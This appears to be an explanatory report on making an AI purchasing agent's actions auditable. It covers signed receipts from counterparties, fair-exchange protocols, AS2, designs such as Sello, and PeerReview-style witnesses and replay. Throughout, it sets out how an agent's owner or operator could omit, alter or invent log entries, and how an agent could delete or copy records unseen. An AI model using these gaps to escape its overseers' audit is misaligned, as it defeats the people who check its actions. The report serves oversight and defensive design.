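- The harness should add a random value to each order before hashing it. Otherwise anyone who can read the log could try every likely quantity until one gave the right hash.

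The log would still contain some orders that A's agent registered but never sent, much like the advance entries in Shaw's tests. An entry would show that the harness prepared an order, and B's acceptance would confirm that the order arrived.

The protection covers only actions that need someone else's cooperation. If A's agent deletes customer records from A's own server or copies them to a laptop, no outside service can block it. A can cover some of these actions by moving the records to a service that another team or company runs, and having it require a promise before it deletes or releases anything. This doesn't protect data already on the agent's machine, and an accomplice who wants the data will accept it without a promise.

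Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to enforce the rule, since refusing an order loses them a sale. If B insists on promises and its competitor C does not, A's agent can order from C. Browser makers, by contrast, lose little by refusing one site's certificate, and sites have to comply because a few makers cover most of the web's users. The rule therefore works best where one service controls something that agents cannot easily get elsewhere, such as access to a bank account or a company's mail system.

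B must also decide what to do when the log is unavailable. If it refuses all orders, a fault at the log stops A's purchasing, but if it accepts them, A has a reason to report faults that never happened. Browser makers face a similar choice. Chrome stops enforcing its logging rule if it has had no updated list of logs for 70 days, so that an old copy of the browser does not reject certificates from newer logs, but that copy will then accept unlogged certificates. For high-value orders, B should probably refuse, and approve more than one log so that a single fault does not stop trade.

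### What the EU, IETF and NIST texts require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisations that use the system monitor its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). A provider can meet both requirements with a single log that its own software writes.

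These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, have until 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until 2 August 2028. A purchasing agent like Firm A's would probably not count as high-risk.

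The IETF, which develops internet standards, has a working draft on identity management for AI agents, known as AIMS. Zhao examined the September 2026 version and reports that it requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. The required fields include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient or an order's quantity, so a log could meet the minimum without recording them.

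AIMS does provide for one record outside the agent, because it relies on an authorization server like the one in Zhao's email case. That server's log is a second record, but it covers permissions, not actions. AIMS is also unfinished and creates no legal duty.

Two drafts from NIST, the US standards institute, are less relevant to the problem. AI 300-1, published in July 2026, covers documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole AI systems to later work. AI 200-2, from August, is a framework for evaluating AI systems.

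None of these texts requires a second record-keeper. Zhao proposes that standards bodies ask deployers to name one for each class of consequential action in every deployment, and to compare the two records routinely. Two more logging standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are close to completion. Zhao could not obtain either, so they might include such a requirement.

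For now, a customer who wants a second record has to ask for it in the contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask the vendor which party writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. If the vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", Zhao advises also asking which record the agent does not write.

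## Getting a signed receipt from the other party

A receipt is supplier B's statement of what it received or did, signed at the time with a key that only B holds. B cannot later change its account without contradicting what it signed, and Firm A cannot forge a receipt from B.

### What a receipt should contain

Researchers call the purpose of such evidence non-repudiation, because it stops a party from falsely denying (repudiating) something it did. Onieva, Zhou and Lopez, in *Multi-Party Non-Repudiation*, list the usual elements, among them both parties' identities, the message or its hash, an identifier and the time. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a definition for AI agents, under which the record of each action must tie together the agent's identity, the action's inputs and outputs, and its position in the session. For order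 4, which was for 4,000 units, B's receipt could look like this:

| Field | B's receipt for order 4 | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | From A's purchasing agent to B's order service | A could present a receipt that B gave another customer |
| Request hash | Hash of the order for 4,000 units | A could claim that the receipt was for 400 units |
| Status and result hash | "Accepted", and the hash of B's reply | The receipt would show only that the order arrived |
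| Time | 11:42:07 | Either side could move the order to before or after a price change |
| Sequence number | 4 | A could throw the receipt away without leaving a gap |

B signs all the fields together, since otherwise A could combine the hash of one order with the time of another. Somebody must also keep the order itself, because an auditor can use the hash to check any version of the order that A or B produces, but cannot recover the quantity from the hash.

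B has to assign the sequence number. If A's harness assigned it, the harness could leave out order 7 and give its number to the next order, as it did in A's log. If B numbers its receipts to A from 1 to 10 and A hands over only nine, the auditor can see which one is missing. A could still drop receipts from the end, so the auditor also needs B's total for the day.

The time on the receipt comes from B's clock, which B can set as it likes. A time-stamping service or a public log can supply a more independent time. An independent time also matters for old receipts, because the certificate that links B to its key eventually expires. Onieva and colleagues note that the signature then counts as evidence only if B made it before the expiry date.

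### Sent, arrived and carried out

A signed document may show that somebody sent an order, that the order arrived, or that the recipient acted on it. Onieva and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about sending and arrival:

- **Evidence of origin** carries the sender's signature, and the recipient keeps it. B can use it to show that the order came from A.
- **Evidence of submission** comes from a delivery agent, such as a messaging company that carries orders between firms. A keeps it to show that it handed the order over for delivery.
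- **Evidence of delivery** also comes from the delivery agent. A keeps it to show that the order reached B.
- **Evidence of receipt** carries the recipient's signature. A keeps it to show that B got the order.

The international standard on non-repudiation, from ISO/IEC (2020), likewise treats origin, submission, transport and delivery as separate services.

None of these shows that B carried out the order. For that, B has to sign a statement of the result, which is why the receipt above includes a status and a hash of B's reply. An order that takes a week to fill needs two receipts, one when B receives the order and another when B ships the goods. Even then, B might sign "dispatched" while the goods are still in its warehouse. If A's staff later find that nothing has come, the signature stops B from denying that it made the statement.

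### Which lies the receipts expose

Suppose A's harness signs every order and B returns a receipt for each one. A then holds B's receipts, and B holds A's signed orders.

| False statement or omission | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A logs order 4 as 400 units | The hash in B's receipt matches an order for 4,000 units, not one for 400 |
| A leaves order 7 out of its log | B has the order with A's signature; if A withholds the receipt, the numbers skip from 6 to 8 |
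| A claims an eleventh order that it never sent | A has no receipt for it, though a lost message would look the same |
| B denies receiving order 4 | A has B's receipt |
| B bills A for 40,000 units on order 4 | B has no order for 40,000 units with A's signature |
| B signs "dispatched" but ships nothing | None in the receipt; A's warehouse has to report it |
| A and B agree to hide order 7 | None, if both destroy their copies and B renumbers its receipts |

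The receipt for order 7 goes back to A, the firm whose log omits that order. An auditor who suspects A should therefore get the signed orders from B, or have B send a copy of every receipt to a place where A cannot delete it.

The signatures are also only as reliable as the protection of the keys. If an employee copies the harness's key, B may hold a validly signed order that A's agent never sent.

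### Why somebody has to sign first

In this arrangement, A signs before it has anything from B, so B can keep the signed order and return no receipt. If the market price then rises, B can deny that the order ever arrived. If the price falls, B can produce A's signature and insist on the sale. Reversing the sequence gives the advantage to A, which can keep B's signed receipt for an agreed order without signing the order itself.

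A fair exchange protocol is meant to prevent this. At the end, either each side has the other's signature or neither has anything useful. Two parties cannot achieve this without a third party that both trust. Pagnia and Gärtner explain why in a 1999 technical report. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give a short proof in *Fair Exchange*, which they credit to Even and Yacobi's work in 1980.

The proof assumes that a fair protocol exists for A and B alone and derives a contradiction. In each round, A sends B a message and B replies. The protocol has to end, so in some round, say the fifth, B's reply gives A the last piece it needs to use B's receipt. B does not trust A, so it will send that reply only if it already has A's signed order in usable form. Just before replying, B therefore has A's signed order, but A does not yet have a usable receipt. If B stops there, the result is unfair, which contradicts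 the assumption.

The argument treats each signature as something a party either has or does not have. Some protocols avoid the argument by releasing signatures bit by bit, but Onieva and colleagues point out that this works only if both sides have equal computing power. In others, the two sides exchange many messages, and the chance of successful cheating depends on the number of rounds. Strict time limits do not remove the need for trust. Garbinato and Rickebusch's *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) covers a model with such limits. *Two Party Fair Exchange* (2023) constructs a scheme without a third party, but for its own definition of strong fairness.

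A and B might accept a lesser guarantee, weak fairness, under which an honest party may end up without the other's signature but can prove to a court or arbitrator that it followed the protocol. Pagnia and colleagues warned that lawsuits are expensive and that in most countries it was unclear what proof a court would accept.

An auditor checking A for omissions needs fairness less than A or B does. If B takes A's signed order and returns nothing, A has no receipt, but the auditor can still get the order from B. The auditor has difficulty when B also withholds the order.

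### Zhou and Gollmann's sealed order

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, use a trusted third party but give it little to do. It never handles the order, only the key that opens it. For A and B, the steps are:

1. A encrypts the order with a fresh key and sends it to B with a label for this exchange and A's signature. B cannot read the order yet.
2. B returns a signed receipt for the encrypted order.
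3. A signs the key and the label and sends them to the third party.
4. The third party signs a confirmation containing the key, the label and both names, and places it in a directory that A and B can read.
5. A and B each download the confirmation, and B decrypts the order.

If A stops after step 2, it has B's receipt for an encrypted order but no confirmation of the key, so it cannot prove that B had access to the contents. Once the confirmation is in the directory, both sides can complete their evidence. B has A's signature on the encrypted order, A has B's receipt for it, and the confirmation links both to the key.

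Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, checked this reasoning with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their model allows for any number of parties, overlapping exchanges, lost messages and parties that quit at any point. They proved that if B gives a judge the encrypted order, A's signature and the confirmation, the judge can conclude that A sent the order. A's evidence is slightly weaker, since it establishes only that B received the encrypted order and could have downloaded the key. B has a reason to download it, though, because B needs the confirmation to win a dispute with A.

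Kim, Park and Baek, in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*, identify another weakness, which is that after step 2 the exchange finishes only if A deposits the key. A could hold B's receipt for a week, watch the market, and complete the order only if the price has moved in its favour. A deadline after which the third party refuses the key would limit the wait.

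### Calling the third party only in a dispute

The third party in the 1996 protocol has to act in every exchange. A purchasing agent may send thousands of orders, and a fault at the third party would hold up all of them. In *Efficient non-repudiation protocol*, Zhou and Gollmann (1997) therefore describe a variant that involves the third party only if one side fails to get the evidence it expects. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner call such protocols optimistic. In theirs, either side can always end the exchange promptly and fairly without the other's cooperation.

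*Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) describes the general method. A first sends B an encrypted signature that only the third party can decrypt, though B can verify that it is the right one. B sends A its own signature in the same form. A then sends its unencrypted signature, and B replies with its own. If nobody cheats or crashes, the third party never learns of the order.

If B does not respond to the first message, A asks the third party to abort. The third party issues a token that cancels the exchange, and neither side gets the other's signature. If A stops after receiving B's encrypted signature, B sends the third party A's encrypted signature and its own readable signature. The third party decrypts A's signature for B and makes B's available to A. It must record which request came first, or A could cancel an exchange that B had already completed.

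Waiting before calling the third party, however, gives the other side an advantage, because for a time that side can choose whether the deal goes through. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that this is true of any fair and timely protocol of this kind. The advantage could matter for an order whose price changes by the minute. For a routine order of 60 units, A would probably do better to send the signed order first and stop buying from suppliers that fail to return receipts.

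### Signed receipts in AS2

Businesses have used signed receipts for about two decades under AS2, a standard for sending orders, invoices and similar documents over the web. *MIME-Based Secure Peer-to-Peer Business Data Interchange Using HTTP* (Moberg and Drummond, 2005) describes the exchange. The sender signs and encrypts a document, requests a signed receipt, and keeps the document with its identifier and hash. The recipient decrypts the document, checks the signature and computes the hash of what it received. It then returns this hash and the identifier in a signed receipt. The sender verifies the recipient's signature and compares the returned hash with the one it kept.

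If B used AS2, A could not pass off B's receipt for order 4 as a receipt for an order of 400 units. But the receipt would confirm only that the order arrived. Its usual status, "processed", means that B's messaging software handled the document successfully. B would accept the order in a separate document. AS2 receipts also have no sequence number, so A could delete one without leaving a gap.

In AS2, the sender sends its message first, and no third party makes the exchange fair. If an expected receipt does not arrive, the partners have to agree on whether the transaction is valid. Moberg and Drummond expect the partners will usually treat it as invalid. Trading partners can work this way because they have a contract and want to keep doing business. An agent that buys once from a service it has just found may have neither protection.

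The standard is still widely used across supply chains, according to *Seeking Guidance on Updating RFC 4130 (AS2 Specification)*, a 2025 message from Petta, the engineer who leads compatibility tests of AS2 software. But the 2005 text recommends the hash function SHA-1 and allows the older MD5, and researchers have found collisions in both. A dishonest sender could prepare two orders with the same hash, obtain a receipt for one and show an auditor the other. The latest draft of a revision, Petta's *AS2 Specification Modernization*, is dated 29 July 2026, and minutes from the IETF working group list cryptography and compatibility with older software among the matters still to settle.

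### What a missing receipt can mean

Suppose A's log contains an order for 300 units and A has no receipt for it. Several histories would explain this:

- A's agent never sent the order.
- The order got lost on the way to B.
- B received it and refused to sign, or B's software failed.
- B signed a receipt that got lost on the way back.
- A received the receipt and deleted it.

Waiting longer may not settle the question. Pagnia and colleagues explain that where messages can take any length of time, A cannot tell a slow network from a partner that has stopped following the protocol.

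A and B can rule out some explanations for a missing receipt by agreeing in advance that B will sign refusals as well as acceptances, so that a rejected order still produces a receipt. Under AS2, a recipient asked for a signed receipt must return one even if it cannot process the document, and must include the reason for the failure. Its software must not let users turn such receipts off.

A should also resend an unanswered order under the same identifier, so that B can recognise the duplicate and return the original receipt without shipping the goods twice. If B numbers its receipts, A can tell whether B issued one that A does not have by checking whether the next receipt skips a number.

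A signed receipt can be missing because of an innocent mistake by the sender. Microsoft traced a few failures in its AS2 service to senders that had omitted the hash algorithm, which the standard requires, from their requests for a signed receipt. An auditor who treated these failures as refusals by the recipient would have blamed the wrong party.

### Sello: receipts from the service the agent calls

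AS2 connects firms that have already exchanged keys and agreed on terms. An AI agent may call dozens of services that have no relationship with its owner, and a separate company may run the agent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello for this situation. Suppose Firm A owns a purchasing agent that an outside operator runs, and A wants to know what the agent ordered without having to trust the operator's log.

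1. The agent sends an order to B with an authorization token, a signed file that shows what the agent may do. The token also contains A's public encryption key. The operator cannot substitute another key without breaking the signature of whoever issued the token.
2. B verifies the token and then carries out or refuses the request.
3. B writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and the result, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
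4. B encrypts the receipt so that only A can read it, and signs the encrypted version with B's own key.
5. B submits it to a public tamper-evident log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
6. Later, A searches the log for the hash of its agent's token, checks the proofs and B's signatures, and decrypts the receipts.

The operator never holds B's signing key, so it can't forge a receipt or alter one in the log without detection. If a thief steals B's key, B can revoke it as of a certain time. A then rejects receipts logged at or after that time, whatever date the thief wrote in them, but still accepts forgeries logged before then.

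The cryptography adds little storage or computing time. A complete signed receipt is 467 bytes, because it contains hashes of the request and result rather than the data itself. On a laptop with an Apple M2 processor, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28. At the slightly slower rate that Figuera measured for batches, an owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These timings come from a simulated log on the same machine, so they exclude the time needed to reach a public one. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. The agent would not have to wait, but a crash between the two steps could lose the receipt for an order that B had already accepted.

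Sello also has limits that faster software would not remove. If the agent acts without calling any service, nobody issues a receipt, so A cannot tell an idle agent from one that is deleting files on the operator's machine. Figuera suggests that chosen services issue a receipt every few seconds regardless of activity. The operator could block this traffic too, and Figuera does not claim to have solved the problem.

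A service may also help the operator lie. If B signs a receipt for an order that never took place, the signature is still valid. A's best chance of detecting this is to notice missing receipts from other services that a real order would have involved, such as a bank or a haulier. This works only if at least one of those services is honest.

**Incomplete retrieval.** When A searches for its agent's receipts, the log might return only nine of ten. All nine would pass every check, because a proof of inclusion shows that a receipt is in the log, not that the search returned every match. The cause may be dishonesty, an incomplete search index, or A searching the wrong log. Sigstore Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, does not index the field that Sello searches by, so finding the receipts at all may require extra software.

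Figuera describes three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its answer includes every match up to a given log size, A could download the whole log and search it, or services could submit each receipt to several independent logs. Sello's first version includes none of these, and its receipts have no sequence numbers. If B numbered the receipts for each token, A would notice that receipt 7 was missing even if the log omitted it.

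The missing number also makes it hard to tell duplicate receipts from repeated actions. To stop a service from presenting one action as two, A must treat receipts as a single event if they have the same service key, token, action type and hashes, and are dated to the same second. Two genuine orders for 60 units in the same second could therefore count as one, unless each order or reply contained something unique.

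Sello is designed to protect an agent's owner against its operator, so it is less useful to an auditor who distrusts the owner. An auditor who has the agent's token can search the log and find, for example, ten receipts from B where A's records have only nine entries. But only A can decrypt the receipts, so the auditor needs A's help to read them, and the search would miss receipts under any second token A used. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator, which would help, but nobody had built this when the paper appeared.

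No service had adopted Sello by then either. Figuera admits that services had no reason to, since no law required receipts and customers were not asking for them. Figuera's suggestions for changing this include requiring receipts by law and having payment systems pay only services that issue them.

### Who holds the signing key in other designs

Many projects now offer signed receipts for AI agents, but the word "receipt" is misleading if the operator's own software signs, because the document is then another entry by the audited party. The table draws mainly on Figuera's survey of 30 May 2026, and some projects may have changed since. It also includes two later designs, *InterSAGE* (August 2026) and *Epistemic Guard* (November 2026).

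| Design | Who holds the signing key | Does the counterparty sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The platform that runs the agent | No |
| Agent Passport System | The agent that takes the action | No |
| Pipelock | A program that the operator runs beside the agent | No; an outside signer was planned |
| AgentROA | A gateway under the operator's control | No |
| Attested Intelligence | A portal on the operator's side | No |
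| Farley's draft standard | Whoever runs the proxy between agent and tool | Only if the tool's owner runs the proxy |
| Signet | The server that provides the tool signs its response with its own key | Yes, since version 0.4 |
| Sello | The service that the agent calls | Yes |
| *InterSAGE* | A software kernel on the agent's side | No |
| *Epistemic Guard* | Whoever runs a proxy outside the agent's process | No, if the operator runs it |

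Signet is the closest to Sello, but Figuera is inconsistent about it. In the description of version 0.4, the tool's server signs with its own key, but the comparison at the end of the paper lists Signet as having no signature from the receiving side. A buyer should ask which applies to the current version.

The two later designs still keep the keys close to the agent. *InterSAGE* prevents the agent's code from reading the key. According to its documentation, a valid signature therefore shows that the named agent performed the recorded action, unless someone has compromised the kernel. This helps against a faulty or hijacked agent. But if Firm A runs the kernel, the firm can still get a valid signature on a false entry, as it could from a logger in protected hardware.

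*Epistemic Guard* moves signing to a separate process and derives all its keys from one master seed, so anyone with the seed can sign any receipt. Its receipts have one field for whether the tool call ran and another for whether it succeeded. An auditor can use these fields to distinguish a call that never ran from one that ran and failed, if the proxy recorded it correctly.

For ordinary purchasing, A may not need any of the new designs. If B already accepts orders over AS2, A can have its agent place them that way, with B signing every receipt. A can also ask B to add a daily count.

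## Keeping linked logs at both ends of an interaction

B's receipt for an order commits B to that order only. A and B get stronger evidence if each keeps a hash-chained log and sends, with every message, a signed hash of its latest log entry. Neither firm can then later drop an order from its own log without contradicting a signed hash that the other holds.

In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed such a system for networks of computers with different owners. They also gave each computer, or node, a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that collect its commitments, inspect its log and check that it ran the right program.

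### How the logs commit to each other

In PeerReview, each entry has a number s, a type t (such as SEND or RECV, for a message sent or received) and contents c. Its fingerprint covers all three and the fingerprint before it:

h_k = H(h_(k-1) || s_k || t_k || H(c_k))

When A sends a message, it signs the number and fingerprint of the message's entry:

a_k = σ_A(s_k, h_k)

Here σ_A means a signature with A's secret key. The signed pair a_k works like a checkpoint that covers A's log up to entry k. An order from A to B goes through these steps:

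1. A's harness adds a SEND entry containing the order and B's name.
2. It sends B the order, the previous fingerprint, the entry's number and the signed commitment.
3. B calculates the new fingerprint from the order it received and checks A's signature against it. If they do not match, B discards the order.
4. B adds a RECV entry, which must include A's commitment, and returns an acknowledgment with a commitment to that entry.
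5. A checks B's commitment in the same way. If no valid acknowledgment arrives, A complains to B's witnesses.

Step 3 would catch A's mistake with order 4. In the toy chain from the first section, the fingerprint before that order is 781. Suppose A's harness logs 400 units, which gives a new fingerprint of 683, but sends B an order for 4,000. B calculates 295 from the order it received, finds that A signed 683, and discards the order.

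A still has to sign first, so the exchange is not fair, but the complaint in step 5 makes B's silence known to others.

### How witnesses check a log

Commitments reveal little unless somebody compares them. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with 10 units of storage that grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each client receives a reasonable reply, and the server can show each one a log that omits the other's request. The clients must pool what they know to discover that the server promised 13 units.

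Nodes therefore forward the commitments they receive to the signer's witnesses. Periodically, a witness asks the signer for every entry from the lowest entry number in those commitments to the highest. The entries must form one chain that includes the fingerprints in all the commitments. A signer that kept two logs cannot produce such a chain, and its own signatures prove the deception. The witness also extracts the commitments that other nodes sent to the signer and forwards them to those nodes' witnesses, in case the signer withheld them to hide another node's misbehavior.

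Hardware can prevent some of these conflicts. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network card that adds a counter and an authentication code to each outgoing message, so that the computer cannot send conflicting statements to different parties. The researchers rebuilt PeerReview on the card as one of four test systems. The other parties must then trust the card's manufacturer.

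A witness also replays the log. It starts its own copy of the node's program from a recent saved state, feeds that copy the logged inputs, and compares the copy's outputs with the logged ones. If A's program is supposed to refuse orders above 800 units, the replayed copy will not send order 4. The witness then has evidence of a fault even though A recorded the order accurately.

Depending on the evidence, a node gives each other node one of three states:

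- **Trusted** means that there is no proof of misconduct and no unanswered complaint.
- **Suspected** means that the node has not acknowledged a message or has not produced log entries that a witness requested. It can clear itself by responding.
- **Exposed** means that there is signed proof of misconduct, which any other node can verify.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees about these states. The first is completeness, in a different sense from the completeness of a log. If a node never acknowledges a correct node's message, every correct node eventually suspects it. If misconduct affects a correct node through any series of messages, every correct node eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, at least one faulty node involved. The second, accuracy, is that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

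The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The program under audit is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs.
- A message between correct nodes eventually arrives if the sender keeps resending it.
- Nobody can break the hash function or forge signatures, and each node's key belongs to one known identity.
- Witnesses have a reference copy of the program.
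- For every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

The last assumption means that A and B must choose witnesses who will not cover for them. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that clients could be witnesses for the services they use, and organisations for their partners. But a witness reads the log, and B's other customers may compete with A, so an outside auditor is probably a better choice for commercial orders.

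### If A, B or both falsify the record

Suppose A's agent sends order 7, for 900 units, and A's log contains only its orders. The fingerprint after order 6 is 291, so the correct commitment for order 7 is "entry 7, 948".

**A omits the order.** B accepts the order only with a valid commitment, so A must sign "entry 7, 948" before it can leave the order out of its log. If A then records order 8 as entry 7, it signs "entry 7, 88" when it sends that order, and B holds two signed versions of entry 7. A could instead number order 8 correctly and skip entry 7, but then it cannot produce an entry that gives 948 when a witness asks for one. A is exposed if it hands over a log that does not match, and suspected if it hands over nothing.

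**B denies receiving the order.** If B acknowledged the order, A holds B's signed commitment to the RECV entry, and B's witnesses can demand that entry. If B never acknowledged it, A sends the order to B's witnesses, who forward it to B. B remains suspected until it responds, and correct nodes can refuse to deal with it in the meantime. A still cannot prove that B received the first copy.

**A invents an order.** As with receipts, if A logs an eleventh order that it never sent, the entry looks like a record of a lost message, because A has no acknowledgment from B. If A asks B's witnesses to demand an acknowledgment, they deliver the order to B, and A has then placed it. A replay may expose the false entry if the logged inputs would not have made A's program send an eleventh order.

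**Both parties omit the order.** If B agrees, A can send the order without a commitment. Neither log then contains the order, and both logs are consistent with every commitment the witnesses hold. A must also falsify the inputs that led to the order, or a replay of its program will produce an order for 900 units that is missing from its log. If the inputs came from A's own staff, A can leave them out.

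B then has to ship 900 units. If it sends instructions to an honest haulier that also uses PeerReview, B's witnesses will learn of them. When the witnesses replay B's log, B's program will not produce shipping instructions without an order, so B is exposed, though A may not be. B can avoid this by logging a false input, such as a request from its warehouse manager to move 900 units. Witnesses cannot check such an input from the messages alone.

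### What PeerReview costs

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a file server, a video-streaming network and an email service whose users store one another's mail. In one test, three nodes of the email service tried to suppress a stored object by reporting that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answers. The table lists some of the overheads measured on 2007 hardware.

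| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty request to a file server and its reply | 0.08 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
| File server's capacity, with two witnesses per server | Full | About one third |
| Email traffic per node, with five witnesses | 18 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |
| Growth of each email node's log | No such log | 14.4 megabytes per hour |

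Signatures accounted for most of the extra time per request, which would hardly matter for an agent that places a few orders an hour. The file servers lost capacity because each also replayed the requests of two others. When requests came in short bursts, the servers regained nearly all of that capacity by postponing audits until quieter times, but this also delays detection.

Overhead rises quickly if every fault must be detected. In a network of 1,000 nodes of which 100 may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses to be sure that at least one is correct, and some of the traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses. With nine random witnesses per node, the chance that all nine are faulty is about 0.1^9, or one in a billion. The chance that any of the 1,000 nodes has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million. The designers estimated that accepting risks of this size would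 let the email service grow from about 130 nodes to more than 10,000.

PeerReview's general approach can take a great deal of resources in practice, according to *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021), which one of PeerReview's designers co-wrote. The paper proposes detecting only the faults that break a particular application's rules. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems that keep identical copies of a log on several machines. By its analysis, copying entries takes 58 percent less communication than with PeerReview.

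Witnesses may also neglect their work, since it mainly benefits others. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents an alternative for networks with selfish nodes.

### TrustChain's paired records

In TrustChain, a design from Delft University of Technology, each participant keeps its own numbered hash chain instead of using assigned witnesses. Each transaction adds one record to each party's chain. For order 7, A signs a record that names B and contains the order and the fingerprint of A's previous record. B signs a matching record in its own chain that refers to record 7 in A's chain.

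Anyone who later considers dealing with A can ask for its chain. If A leaves out record 7, its chain has a gap. If A signs a different record 7, anyone who obtains both versions can prove the conflict. Participants share records with one another so that someone is more likely to discover such a conflict.

This avoids the need for assigned witnesses, but no particular node has to look for the conflict. If B doesn't share its copy of order 7 and A shows everyone else a chain with a different record 7, the deception can last until some node sees both versions. TrustChain also doesn't replay programs, so a correctly paired record of an order for 4,000 units shows that A and B agree about the order, but not that A's agent was allowed to place it.

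### Replaying programs that make random choices

Replay works only if the witness can recreate everything that influenced the program, which may include the time and random numbers. PeerReview logs the time of each event and saves the seed, the starting value from which a program calculates its random numbers. The witness's copy then runs the same way as the original.

Revealing the seed also lets anyone who has it calculate future random numbers. Suppose B picks orders at random for a quality inspection. If B reveals its seed so that auditors can check past choices, A can work out which orders B will inspect next. Choosing a new seed after each audit would prevent this, but B could then try many seeds and keep one that picks the orders it prefers.

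*CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) solves this with a sequence of values that is easy to check but hard to extend without a secret key. The parties first choose the starting value together by a procedure that works like a coin toss, so B cannot pick it. B then uses its secret key to calculate each new value from the one before. Anyone can recover the previous value by cubing the new one, dividing by a public number n and keeping the remainder.

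With n = 33, for example, a sequence might begin 5, 14, 20, 26. An auditor who has 26 can cube it to get 17,576, divide by 33 and find the remainder 20. The same steps turn 20 into 14, and 14 into 5, the agreed start. To find the value after 26, the auditor would need B's key. (Anyone can work out the key when n is 33, but not when n has hundreds of digits.) B uses hashes of these values as its random numbers.

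With a 1,024-bit n, Backes and colleagues could generate a random number in under 20 microseconds and verify one in under 10. B can still predict its own future numbers, so an auditor should not rely on them to surprise B.

### Accountable Virtual Machines

PeerReview requires programmers to modify each program so that others can replay it. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by running the unmodified program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The software that runs the virtual machine logs all messages and anything else that could change the outcome, such as the exact moment of a timer signal. An auditor can then replay the whole simulated computer.

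Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues tested the idea on Counterstrike, an online shooting game. As they point out in their conference slides, each player's computer keeps its own count of that player's ammunition, so other players cannot see whether the count is correct. But in a replay using the genuine game, the player will run out of ammunition when they should. If the cheater's computer reported further shots, its messages will not match the replay.

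The researchers downloaded 26 existing cheats and found that the method could detect all of them without information about how they worked. Logging reduced the game's frame rate by 13 percent, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and added about 5 milliseconds to the network delay. Each player's compressed log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour.

A cheater controls the software that writes the log but gains little by altering the log, because no logged inputs will make the replay produce messages that the genuine game could not have sent. To save time, an auditor can replay only some parts of the log, but may then miss a change in an unchecked part that affects everything after it.

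### Why AI models are harder to replay

An AI model's output is usually partly random, and rerunning the model with the same random seed may not reproduce it. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Computers round after each addition, so the totals can differ slightly, which can change the next word. If A's agent ordered 250 units and the replay orders 300, a witness cannot tell whether A falsified its log or the model produced a different answer on the replay.

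One partial solution is to treat the model's replies as inputs and replay only the harness. A witness could then catch a harness that orders 4,000 units after the model asked for 400, but not one that logs an invented reply, unless the model provider signed the real one. The replay also would not show whether 400 was a sensible quantity. PeerReview compares a node with a correct copy of its program, but nobody has a reference model that always answers correctly.

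### Audita's records for AI agents

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) adapts linked records and replay to groups of AI agents and robots. The agents communicate over one channel, and a recorder stores their signed messages in a shared record. In each message, the sender cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. Recipients acknowledge every delivery. At regular intervals, the recorder signs a Merkle root over the new messages. Several parties can co-sign the root so that no single party can rewrite the record.

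Suppose A's planning agent asks for 400 units and its purchasing agent orders 4,000, citing that request. An investigator can see that the purchasing agent changed the quantity. If someone later deletes the request, its hash remains in the order's citation, so the investigator knows that a message is missing. The formal guarantee doesn't cover messages deleted before the recorder signs the next root.

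Du and Chen replace PeerReview's reference program with stated duties, such as ordering the quantity requested. After harm occurs, their software removes or changes a message, reruns the events and checks whether the harm still happens. It labels an agent culpable only if the agent's own signed conduct broke a duty and contributed to the harm.

The rerun is exact only under strict conditions. The operator must fix the model, the seed and the software versions, and run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. For models that another company hosts, Du and Chen compare many reruns with and without the message. They report a cause only if the frequency of harm falls by at least

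δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

where δ is the smallest reduction that matters, α is the accepted chance of a false report, and n is the number of reruns of each kind. If α is 5 percent and n is 100, the second term is about 0.30. To establish that a message raised the risk of harm by at least 10 percentage points, the investigator has to observe a drop of about 40. With 1,000 reruns of each kind, a drop of about 19 points is enough.

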